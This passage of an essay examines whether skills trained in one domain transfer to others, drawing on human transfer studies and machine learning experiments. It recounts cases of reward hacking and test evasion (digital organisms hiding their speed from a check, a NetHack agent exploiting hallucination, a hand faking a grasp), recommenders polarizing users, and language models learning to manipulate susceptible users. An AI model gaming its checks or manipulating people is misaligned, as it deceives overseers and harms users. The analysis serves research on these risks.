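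Norway is an example of the second kind. Between 1955 and 1972 the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but different areas made the change at different times. Researchers could therefore compare young men from areas with and without the extra schooling, using the IQ tests that more than 100,000 of them took on entering military service. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015), each extra year of schooling raised IQ scores by 3.7 points on average.

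Eriksson and colleagues think the third kind of study overestimates the benefit of education. Suppose two ten-year-olds both score 110 on an IQ test, but one was lucky and the other unlucky, and their true levels are 105 and 115. The second child is more likely to go to university and to score well as an adult. Researchers who treat the two as equals at age ten will attribute some of that adult difference to university. All eight studies of higher education in the meta-analysis had this weakness. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for it in a large British data set, and also allowed for an adult test that couldn't distinguish well between high scorers, they estimated a benefit of only 0.4 points per year of higher education. The correction doesn't affect the estimates from birthdays and school-leaving laws, which don't rely on earlier scores to make people comparable.

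Those estimates are good evidence that schooling raises test scores, though it may not do so through far transfer. Pupils spend hundreds of hours a year on many subjects, and intelligence tests draw on vocabulary, arithmetic and practice with abstract puzzles, so the common-elements theory would predict some improvement. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* found that education was linked to particular skills rather than to general ability. This fits many small improvements better than a rise in general ability.

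Research on learning to program more directly challenges the idea that far transfer doesn't exist. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2018), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, combined 105 studies with an average of 25 hours of training. Students improved by 0.75 standard deviations on tests of programming and by 0.47 on tests of other skills. The benefits were clearest in creative thinking, mathematics and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), and weakest in literacy and school achievement.

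Programming has more in common with other subjects than chess does. A programmer has to break a problem into parts, think abstractly and test each step, all of which help in mathematics. But the far-transfer effect again depended heavily on the control group. It was 0.64 in comparisons with untreated groups and only 0.15 in comparisons with groups that received other teaching, and about 70 per cent of all the results came from comparisons with untreated groups. Published studies also reported larger effects than studies outside the regular journals. An effect of 0.15 is still larger than those for music and working memory, so programming may be a modest exception.

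### Carrying over a strategy

All these experiments measure whether training in one field makes people better at another. A cross-domain strategy may need much less, because a person can use a single idea from one field in another without becoming more intelligent or gaining any general skill.

The best-known experiments on this question use a medical puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue they pass through. Weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, where their combined strength destroys it.

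In work published in 1980 and 1983, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak began by giving some people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead there, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general divides the army into small groups, sends each along a different road and has them all arrive at the same time.

About 10 per cent of people solved the medical puzzle without the story, and about 30 per cent solved it after reading the story. When the experimenters also told people that the story might help, about 75 per cent solved it. Most people could therefore apply the general's plan to the tumour, but fewer than half of those who could do so thought of it without the hint. If the groups were otherwise alike, then among people who would not have solved the puzzle anyway, the story alone helped about 22 per cent, and the story with the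 hint helped about 72 per cent.

In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the hint reduces the demands on memory. War and medicine are very different fields, but in most other respects this was an easy case, because people had read the story in the same room a short time before. In ordinary life, people may have learned the useful idea years earlier, and nobody points it out. Gick and Holyoak also found that people were more likely to see the solution without a hint if they had compared two stories with the same underlying plan. The comparison helped them notice the plan itself, apart from details such as armies and fortresses.

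This difficulty also differs from the one in the training experiments, where the student who memorized digits had learned nothing he could use on letters. Readers of the fortress story already knew a solution that could work on the tumour, and one sentence from an experimenter was often enough to make them use it. Weeks of chess or memory training produce no comparable jump in general ability.

### What this predicts for machines

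The training experiments don't show that a system trained on one task will stay within it, because they measure what some extra training adds to a mind that is already general. The children in both groups can talk, count, make plans and guess what other people want. Subtracting one group's progress from the other's removes everything they have in common. An effect of zero therefore means that the training didn't help with the other tasks, which the children may already have been able to do.

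Likewise, a chess professional who thinks of bribing an arbiter can still use what they learned before specializing, and so can a language model that developers have trained further on one task.

We can infer even less from the experiments about a system such as AlphaZero, which learned only chess, because no person has ever known only chess. A system with one skill might transfer less than people do, because it has so little to combine that skill with. It might also transfer more, because learning a first skill could require it to develop abilities that a child already has before the first chess lesson. The estimates for schooling slightly support the second possibility, since they are largest for the youngest pupils. But those estimates come from different kinds of study, and even a child starting school has already learned a language and much else.

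The common-elements theory gives a more useful prediction because it is based on whether another field uses what a system has learned. AlphaZero has learned to judge chess positions, and persuading an arbiter doesn't involve judging any. A language model has learned about chess, arbiters and bribery from the same body of text, so it already has the elements of a strategy like bribing the arbiter. Experiments on people can't show whether neural networks reuse what they learn in the way the theory describes, but they suggest what to look for.

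For systems with broad knowledge, the fortress experiments are probably the better guide. They suggest that a system could know everything a strategy requires and still fail to find it, and that a small change in its instructions could be enough for it to succeed. But a low success rate is not very reassuring. If one person in ten solves the puzzle unaided, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 people working separately will solve it. A company may run the same model many thousands of times on slightly different versions of a task, and one success may be enough to do harm.

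### Evolution and the Moon

Some people, including the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, think human evolution shows that narrow training can produce general ability. Natural selection favoured only traits that helped pass on genes. Our ancestors had no rockets, so selection could not have favoured skill at building them. Yet it produced minds that could work out how to reach the Moon. Training a machine on a simple score, the argument goes, might also produce abilities that reach far beyond the task.

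Evolution selected our ancestors by a narrow criterion, leaving descendants, but meeting it took a wide range of skills. They had to find food in changing climates, make tools, track animals, raise children, form alliances and work out who was lying to them. An ability to learn and reason about new things would have helped with all of these. AlphaZero, by contrast, trained only on board games.

Culture broadened the training further. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without going to the Moon. The engineers who eventually sent people there had years of education on top of the abilities that evolved for survival on the savannah, and they used mathematics and physics that earlier generations had worked out and written down. They were also part of a larger effort, the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people at its height.

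Natural selection favors reproductive success in beavers and wasps just as it does in people, yet their abilities, though impressive, are much more specialized. The same simple criterion can therefore produce either general or specialized abilities, and what a species had to do to meet it seems to matter more.

The reply doesn't fully refute the argument. Our ancestors' lives, however varied, never included calculus or orbital mechanics, and culture can't be the whole explanation, because human minds had to be able to create it. Evolution shows that abilities can extend far beyond the situations that produced them, so a system may be able to do things its training never rewarded. But evolution's training of humans was already broad, so the example gives much less reason to expect the same from a system trained on only one kind of problem.

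## Can trial and error lead a system to a trick nobody foresaw?

Trial and error does not need the extensive knowledge that people already have when they transfer a skill or an idea. It repeats variation, feedback and selection. For example, an evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a set of designs, scores each one and copies the best into the next generation.

Trial and error finds a trick more easily when each part of the trick raises the score on its own. Suppose a trick takes three actions, and the system happens on each of them once in 100 attempts. If only the complete sequence raises the score, the system will need about a million attempts on average. If each action raises the score a little, the system can keep the first while it searches for the second, and it will need only about 300.

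### A circuit that picked up radio waves

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, a component that stores charge, but Layzell supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in many ways. A computer proposed settings for the switches, built each circuit on the board and measured its output.

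Layzell began by rewarding only oscillation, but transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so selection had nothing to work on. He therefore gave partial credit for any output at all:

$$\text{fitness}=\begin{cases} a+k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\big(f_{\text{target}}-|f_{\text{target}}-f|\big) & \text{if } f>60\text{ Hz}\\[4pt] a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency over 20 samples, and $k$ is a constant. The expression in brackets is largest when the frequency matches the target, and the ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards steadiness. The $a$ on its own rewards a strong signal even if it is noise.

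Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target. But some circuits scored well even though an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. The printed tracks on the circuit board were acting as an aerial, and these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The waves happened to stay steady for the two thousandths of a second that each measurement lasted. Partial credit had made it possible to find both the oscillators and these radio receivers.

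Other circuits depended on their surroundings in stranger ways. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current escaped through it. Some stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the effects its programmer thought to include. Nobody simulating an oscillator would add the emissions of the office computers. They are right about physics, but software also has unplanned effects. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 student competition in which programs played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. Opening with such a move often won the game, because the opposing programs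 enlarged their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

That network only chose squares, yet it won by disabling its opponents. AlphaZero can make only legal chess moves, so it could not have found the same trick.

### Programs that stopped copying themselves during a test

Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Organisms that perform certain tasks run faster and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms come to withstand harmful mutations, so he needed to stop their copying speed from improving. Each time a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

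Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They looked harmless in the test, so the system returned them to the population, where they copied faster than their parents had.

Selection explains this apparent deception without any intention on the organisms' part. Mutations changed the programs at random. Ofria's filter deleted those that copied quickly in the test, so the fast copiers that remained were those whose code happened to respond differently to the test's inputs, so that their speed didn't show up there.

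Ofria first tried drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because some organisms evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

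### Cases from reinforcement learning

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such accounts from more recent machine learning. In one, researchers were training agents to win small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, with each agent controlling one soldier or vehicle. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in opponent program then took over the units and fought fairly well, so the rewards went up and the team assumed that the agents were learning to fight. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in program no longer took over.

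A second example comes from NetHack, a game set in a dungeon full of monsters. An agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, far more than earlier methods, without leaving the first level. It hunted down and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate. While the player hallucinates, the monsters on the screen keep changing their appearance at random. Often, a monster next to the player eventually looked like the Oracle, and the software that checked whether the agent had reached the Oracle counted that as success.

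Earlier agents had trained on the game with the same flaw but never found it. The researchers had given their agent extra rewards for whatever a language model judged to be progress, and they suspect that these rewards led it to explore more widely and reach rarer parts of the game. If they are right, a task can seem free of loopholes only because agents have not explored it enough to find them.

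In the third case, researchers trained a controller to hold plasma steady inside a real tokamak, a type of fusion reactor that confines hot gas with magnets. It held the plasma for two seconds, which impressed the physicists, but it did so partly by using magnetic coils installed for a different purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. No engineer would have tried it, but the controller had no information about strain. The physicists asked the team not to do it again, so the team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

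Trial and error can also lead to unforeseen tricks when a person judges the attempts. In an older experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, a person watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones in which it seemed closest to grasping an object. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. It didn't need any idea of a viewer to learn this, because the clips that fooled the viewer earned rewards.

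Dharna and colleagues conclude that a system able to reach its goal by leaving its intended limits will do so, but their own cases don't support such a strong claim. Half of Layzell's runs produced real oscillators, and the earlier NetHack agents didn't find a loophole that was available to them. Both collections also contain only stories that researchers found surprising enough to submit or publish, so they are good evidence of what can happen but a poor guide to how often.

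### A classifier that keeps its errors up

Most of these systems act on something, even if it is only a game. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether a system that only labels pictures could also end up manipulating the people who run it. His example is a network that estimates the probability of melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of skin.

The programmers train the network on ten datasets at once. When the error rate on one dataset stays below 0.1 for a few runs, they consider it learned and replace it with a harder one. Meanwhile a second process, called the outer loop, adjusts training settings such as how fast the network learns. These settings are evaluated by the average error over many runs.

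Suppose that the error on a new dataset starts at 0.45 and that honest training brings it down to 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and then 0.05. After three runs at 0.05, the programmers swap the dataset for a new one, and the cycle starts again. The average error over the seven runs is

$$\frac{0.45+0.35+0.25+0.15+3\times 0.05}{7}\approx 0.19$$

With ten datasets at different points in the cycle, the average stays near 0.19. Suppose other settings make learning stall at 0.11. No dataset falls below 0.1, so the programmers never replace one, and the average settles at 0.11. The outer loop compares only the averages, so it keeps the settings with the lower one, even though they produce the worse classifier. The trick works by stopping the programmers from replacing datasets, although the network outputs only probabilities.

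The pressure depends on the exact replacement rule. If the programmers kept each learned dataset for 13 runs instead of three, each at 0.05, honest training would average just under 0.11 and the outer loop would select it.

Armstrong gives another example, in which the rule is a safety precaution. If the error on any dataset suddenly doubles, the programmers train on that dataset alone until it recovers. Suppose nine datasets have an error of 0.20 and the tenth has 0.05, for an average of 0.185. If the tenth jumps to 0.10, it becomes the only dataset in use, and the average drops to 0.10. Settings that cause such jumps on easy datasets will therefore look like an improvement.

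Ordinary training steps create no such pressure. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates how each parameter affects the error on the current batch of images and changes the parameters to reduce it. The calculation doesn't include which dataset the programmers will supply next week. At an error of 0.11, gradient descent pushes towards 0.10 and lower, even though success will bring harder work. An evolutionary search that scores each candidate only on the current batch also ignores later datasets. Armstrong's example therefore needs the outer loop, or something else that compares results over a longer period.

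Armstrong conceded that manipulation is much less likely when training is episodic, meaning that nothing a system does in one episode affects the next. But he replied that developers must be sure that the episodes really are separate and that no outer loop is running. A programmer can easily create an outer loop by accident, by trying several settings and keeping the one with the best monthly figures.

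### When outputs change later inputs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested a version of this argument in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. They call an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and revealed if the system would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

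One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are as follows:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round, but it lowers the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set their learners to maximize only the present round's reward, so a learner that works as intended should defect.

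With ordinary training, the learners defected almost every time. The researchers then kept the rewards the same but added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes their settings. Many learners now cooperated. Each learner's own updates still pushed it towards defecting, but those that happened to cooperate had better results when the outer loop compared them, so their copies spread. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

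Another result suggests that an outer loop isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, again with no weight on the future. In three of five experiments, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated right after cooperating, when the reward was 0, and mostly defected right after defecting, when the reward was −1/2. The effect of the previous move therefore made cooperation look about as good as defection. Armstrong's other condition failed here because the rounds were not separate, and the link between them affected even a learner designed to ignore the future.

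The same paper includes a simple simulation of a news recommender, which is scored on how well it predicts what users will click on. Each recommendation makes a user more interested in similar articles, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. The recommender can therefore improve its accuracy by learning what people like, or by ending up with people who are easier to predict. Population-based training made it more accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only above 60 per cent accuracy, so weak recommenders seem not to have found the incentive. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among parallel copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's actions went to the next one. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not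 in the news simulation.

When developers train a recommender for long-term engagement, later clicks count toward its score, so it doesn't need a hidden incentive to influence users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used Q-learning to train a simulated recommender that chose political content. It consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations, because polarized users then clicked more reliably on content that matched their new views. This strategy is harder to learn than one that is rewarded immediately, because the early recommendations earn their full reward only later.

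Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared long-term and short-sighted recommenders in another simulation. They measured how far each one moved users' preferences from where they would have drifted under random recommendations. The long-term recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one. But the short-sighted one also pushed preferences towards a single point, even though it had no incentive to change them, and did 40 per cent worse than a recommender with a penalty for such shifts.

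In all three simulations, the researchers decided how users would respond, so the results show what a learner will do if people can be swayed in that way. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence real recommenders have. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on part of the loop between a recommender's output and users' behaviour. A recommender that rarely shows someone a type of content learns little about whether they would like it. When a temporary intervention showed people more of one type, their responses gave the system new information, which changed their later feeds. This shows that the loop can operate outside simulations. But people designed the intervention, and the experiment doesn't show a recommender steering users to make them easier to please.

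Feedback from users can also teach a system to treat some users differently from others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. The models' earlier training had included text about persuasion, so trial and error probably selected among abilities they already had. A recommender that starts without such knowledge would have to find a tactic just by choosing which posts to show.

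### How far such tricks have reached

Some of these tricks are far from the task in subject matter. Radio reception has little to do with making an oscillator, and crashing another program's memory has nothing to do with placing five marks in a row. But the systems could reach all of them through the kinds of actions they were already taking. The circuit only had to connect an aerial, the five-in-a-row player only had to name a distant square, and the score rose within the same trial. The NetHack agent needed a longer sequence, but it played the game over and over, and every part of the sequence was an ordinary move. The simulated recommenders' trick took the longest to work, because it gave up some clicks now for more later, but it used the same kind of choice they made at every step.

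Bribing a chess arbiter is different because a system would have to get hold of money, contact the right person and make an acceptable offer, and the first two steps would bring no reward. None of the cases here involves a narrow system stumbling through such a chain of unrewarded steps, and the arithmetic of the three-step trick suggests why. The low odds of finding such a chain by chance give some protection when a system learns slowly, such as a laboratory robot that could take years to make a million attempts. They give much less protection when the chain is short and the system keeps learning while it serves the public, since a large recommender can make a million choices in minutes.

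## What carries over in networks trained on one task from scratch?

The odds against finding a long trick by chance apply to a system that starts with none of the steps. A network that had already learned some of the steps on another task would have fewer left to find. Researchers can't isolate a single skill in people, but they can train a network on one task and nothing else.

### Two ways to test a network

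To measure transfer, researchers train a network on task A, then test it on task B, either directly (zero-shot transfer) or after some training on B. In both cases, they compare it with a network that was not trained on A.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose both networks score 2 per cent on B at first, but after an hour of training on B, the one already trained on A scores 60 per cent and the other scores 30. Training on A made B easier to learn without teaching the network to do B. If developers stop training a system before deploying it, the direct test is the relevant one, because the system will get no training on new tasks.

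### Why features carry over, and why they get in the way

A neural network processes its input in layers, each working on the output of the one before. In a network that recognizes photographs, the early layers usually come to detect edges and patches of colour, which are as useful for telling cars apart as for telling dogs apart. Later layers combine these into features more specific to the task. The networks that learned a combined skill only when they were also trained on simpler ones may have worked similarly. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computed the simple parts and the second put them together.

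Many game-playing networks use convolution, which applies small filters, often three squares by three, across the whole board. Each filter responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs, so one that learns to detect a useful pattern on a small board will also detect it on a large one.

Features learned on A can also harm performance on B. This negative transfer arises because training on B changes the parameters in small steps from their starting values, so a network strongly shaped by A may end up worse at B than one that starts with random parameters.

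### From one board game to another

AlphaZero's designers trained a separate network for each game. They could not have used the chess network for Go without changing it, because its inputs describe 64 squares and chess pieces, while Go has 361 points and only one kind of stone. *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) states that a way of judging positions can transfer between two games only if positions in both games are described in the same way, or if someone can translate between the descriptions.

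In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) wrote rules for translating between games. They used Ludii, a program that describes more than 500 games in a common language. Their method matched the part of the input showing a player's pieces in one game with the same part in another. When the pieces had different names, it compared their rules and chose the closest match.

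They trained an AlphaZero-style network on each game for 20 hours. Each network then played a new game against an opponent that had trained on that game for 20 hours. They repeated the contest after giving the transferred network 20 hours of training on the new game. In this second test, a win rate near 50 per cent means that the earlier game made no difference, and a much lower one means negative transfer. Some of the results were:

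| First game | New game | Wins without further training | Wins after 20 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11×11 board | Hex, 19×19 board | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 19×19 board | Hex, 11×11 board | 0% | 45% |
| Hex, 11×11 board | Misère Hex, 11×11 board | 0% | 98% |
| Gomoku | Connect6 | 37% | 95% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0% | 36% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13×13 board | Hex, 13×13 board | 0% | 0% |

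In Hex, players take turns placing stones, and the first to connect two opposite sides of the board wins. In misère Hex, that player loses. A network trained on ordinary Hex lost every game of misère Hex, presumably because it kept trying to connect. But after 20 hours of practice, it won 98 per cent of its games. It probably still had useful features for judging connections, which a test without practice would have missed, and only had to learn that connections were now bad.

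The perfect score on the larger Hex board is less impressive than it looks, because games on large boards take longer and need more computation, so the opponent got through less training in its 20 hours. The results in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, have a similar problem. The network trained on minishogi, a five-by-five version of the game, won 97 per cent of its shogi games, but a network trained on Hasami shogi also won 53 per cent without further training. Hasami shogi has only one type of piece, while shogi has 14, counting promoted ones. Training on Hasami shogi is unlikely to teach shogi as well as training on shogi itself, so the shogi opponent was probably weak.

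Part of both players' skill also came from a search outside the networks. It tried out 800 continuations per move under the new game's rules, so even a network trained on another game didn't have to work out which moves were legal or what effect they had.

Direct transfer between games with different rules mostly failed. Soemers and colleagues tried every pairing of six games that players win by completing a line. In 27 of the 30 cases, the transferred network won fewer than 5 per cent of its games. The other three all involved moving to Connect6, in which players place two stones per turn and need six in a row. After 20 more hours of training, many of the networks had learned the new games well. All 30 win rates were at least 43 per cent, and three were above 90.

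Transfer was worst from Diagonal Hex, in which only diagonal connections count. A network trained on the 13×13 version lost every game of ordinary Hex on a board of the same size, even after retraining. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules may differ too much. They also point out that some versions of Diagonal Hex often end in draws, while Hex never does, so the network's predictions of the result may have been badly wrong. Neither explanation is complete, because a network trained on 9×9 Diagonal Hex won all its games on the 13×13 Hex board after the same retraining. Some of these differences may also be luck, since each game had only one trained network.

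The second test favours transfer because the transferred network had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for only 20. A high win rate therefore shows that the first game helped, but not that it helped more than another 20 hours on the new game would have. The networks also differed in size in some pairings. When Soemers and colleagues made them the same size, the minishogi network's win rate at shogi after retraining fell from 87 to 65 per cent.

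Later, larger-scale work found similarly mixed results. *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024) summarizes tests of transfer in both directions for 150 pairs of game variants. Many networks played the new variant successfully without further training, but some showed negative transfer even after further training.

Even in the best cases, the network was still choosing moves on a board, as it had in training, and people had connected the new game's inputs and outputs to those of the old game. A chess network might contain features useful for another task, but it can't use them until someone connects that task's inputs and outputs to the network's.

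### How much data is a transfer worth?

Win rates depend on the opponent, so they are hard to compare across experiments. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data instead. They trained networks on English text, then fine-tuned them on programs in the language Python and tested how well they predicted more Python. The effective data transferred, $D_T$, is the extra Python that a network of the same size would have needed to do equally well if it had started from scratch. When Python was scarce, the results followed a simple formula:

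$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position. For transfer from text to Python, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38. A network with 100 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python therefore gets

$$D_T \approx 19{,}000 \times (3\times10^5)^{0.18} \times (10^8)^{0.38} \approx 19{,}000 \times 9.7 \times 1{,}096 \approx 2.0\times10^8$$

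The training on text was equivalent to about 200 million characters of Python, or about 670 times the amount the network actually received. The formula is only approximate. For a network with 40 million parameters, it gives a multiple of about 475, but Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 off their measurements.

Earlier training on material closer to the new task transferred better. When half the earlier training consisted of programs in other languages, $k$ rose to 210,000 and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096. With these values, the same calculation gives about 770 million characters, nearly four times as many as before.

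The advantage of starting with text shrinks as the amount of Python grows, and for small networks it became a disadvantage (negative transfer). Networks with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Some networks that started with text never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data a fresh network needed to get close to its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, as if the parameters had hardened. They didn't test whether better training settings would have fixed it.

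They also studied only one target, Python, and one type of network. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposed a different formula, with a term called the transfer gap for the limit on how much additional pretraining can help with the new task. English text is a very broad source, and Python programs contain English comments and names, so we can't learn from either formula what a network trained only on chess would carry over to other tasks.

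Most of this measures faster learning. If the network sees no Python in fine-tuning, $D_F$ is zero and so is $D_T$, whatever the network already knows. Hernandez and colleagues avoid this by setting $D_F$ to a single character, which for the network above gives about 21 million characters of effective data. So text taught the network something about Python before any fine-tuning. They concluded that most of the benefit was transfer, not the result of a little Python hidden in the text, because when they added a known amount of Python, the effect was larger than they would expect if hidden Python were the explanation.

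### Training on patterns without meaning

English and Python share some words, but other researchers have found that training networks on abstract patterns helps even with tasks that seem unrelated to those patterns.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) used elementary cellular automata in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 256 possible rules. Some rules soon make the whole row uniform, others make repeating stripes or apparent noise, and a few produce intricate structures.

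Zhang and colleagues trained separate networks, built like the early language model GPT-2, each to predict the behaviour of a different rule. They then froze each network except its input and output layers, which they trained on new tasks. The new tasks included solving puzzles with coloured shapes, playing the counting game Nim and predicting strong chess players' next moves.

Networks trained on more complex patterns generally did better. The correlation between complexity and performance was 0.73 on the easy puzzles, 0.63 on Nim, 0.44 on chess and 0.39 on the hard puzzles. Too much disorder seemed to hurt, since several of the chaotic rules led to poor results on the hard puzzles and chess. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity.

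The experiments support a much weaker claim. Nearly all the networks solved the puzzles given enough training, so the puzzle score measured how quickly they learned. The Nim score also measured speed. The chess score measured final accuracy, but only after training on a large collection of human games. Its correlation with complexity was 0.44, which means that complexity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in chess scores between networks. None of the networks could do anything with a chess game until it had new input and output layers.

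Lee, Han and colleagues later used such patterns as a short warm-up before training networks on ordinary text (*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, 2026). They generated the patterns on a 12×12 grid, with a different rule for each sequence, so a network had to work out the rule from the earlier part of the sequence to predict what came next. In their larger networks, the warm-up reduced perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next piece of text, by 4 to 6 per cent. Networks with the warm-up also reached the final perplexity of those without it up to 1.6 times as fast. The patterns worked better than a warm-up on about ten times as much real text.

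Reasoning improved less evenly. The share of school maths problems that a network solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts each, the score rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent. Most of the benefit came through the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier parts of the input. Other layers transferred well only when the patterns suited the later material. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that copying only some layers can help more than copying them all.

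Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested what these warm-ups teach. Earlier researchers had used nested and overlapping brackets and thought they taught something like grammar, since sentences also contain phrases inside phrases. In networks with 3 billion parameters, a warm-up on brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points, while one on ordinary text added only 0.2. At 7 billion parameters, the brackets still added 0.6 points. Performance on a grammar test hardly changed, but the networks improved more reliably at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage.

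Three of the warm-ups helped, and all three required finding a particular item earlier in the sequence, such as the opening bracket that matched a closing one. A fourth task, deleting repeated symbols from a list, looks just as abstract but only requires keeping track of which symbols have appeared. It lowered the average score by 7.2 points, even though the warm-up lasted 500 steps and was followed by 10,000 steps of training on text. Yamaguchi and colleagues think it may have failed because it doesn't require finding a particular item.

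If so, the results fit Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of common elements surprisingly well. Brackets and English are visibly similar in their nested structure, but the networks probably carried over a way of looking things up, so it is hard to judge from the subject matter alone how far a skill will transfer. Looking things up is useful in almost any task, but it doesn't supply the knowledge that an arbiter might accept a bribe.

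### Learning quickly and already knowing how

To use a strategy it has never practised, a deployed system must be competent without further training. Some of the board-game networks were competent in a new game without it, and the networks trained on text showed a little competence in Python. The cellular-automaton experiments are more surprising but less relevant here, because every network trained on the new kind of material before its test. These results give little reason to expect a strategy outside the game from a system like AlphaZero, which has fixed parameters and can output only chess moves.

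Faster learning matters more when a system keeps training while people use it. A trick with three unrewarded steps might take a million attempts to find by chance. If earlier training made the search 1.6 times as fast, it would still take 625,000 attempts. A speedup of 670 times, like the one in the Python example, would cut that to about 1,500. Nobody has measured the speedup for a trick of this kind, and earlier training could slow the search if old habits got in the way.

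A system can also adapt without changing its parameters. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *One for All* that conventional reinforcement learning usually produces behaviour that fails on new tasks without more training. But a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can use a record of its recent situations, actions and rewards to adjust what it does next. In an earlier experiment described in the paper, a transformer trained only on tasks with a simulated four-legged robot adapted in this way to controlling a robot arm and balancing a pole on a cart.

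*One for All* also proves that a transformer with fixed parameters can estimate how much reward a given way of behaving will bring in different fields, as long as the rewards in those fields share a suitable mathematical form. The proof doesn't cover how the network would then choose better actions. Such a network isn't competent at a new task from the start, but it can learn the task from experience after its developers have stopped training it. To do so, it must receive the results of its attempts as input, and AlphaZero's chess network doesn't receive them.

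## What changes when the specialist is built from a general language model?

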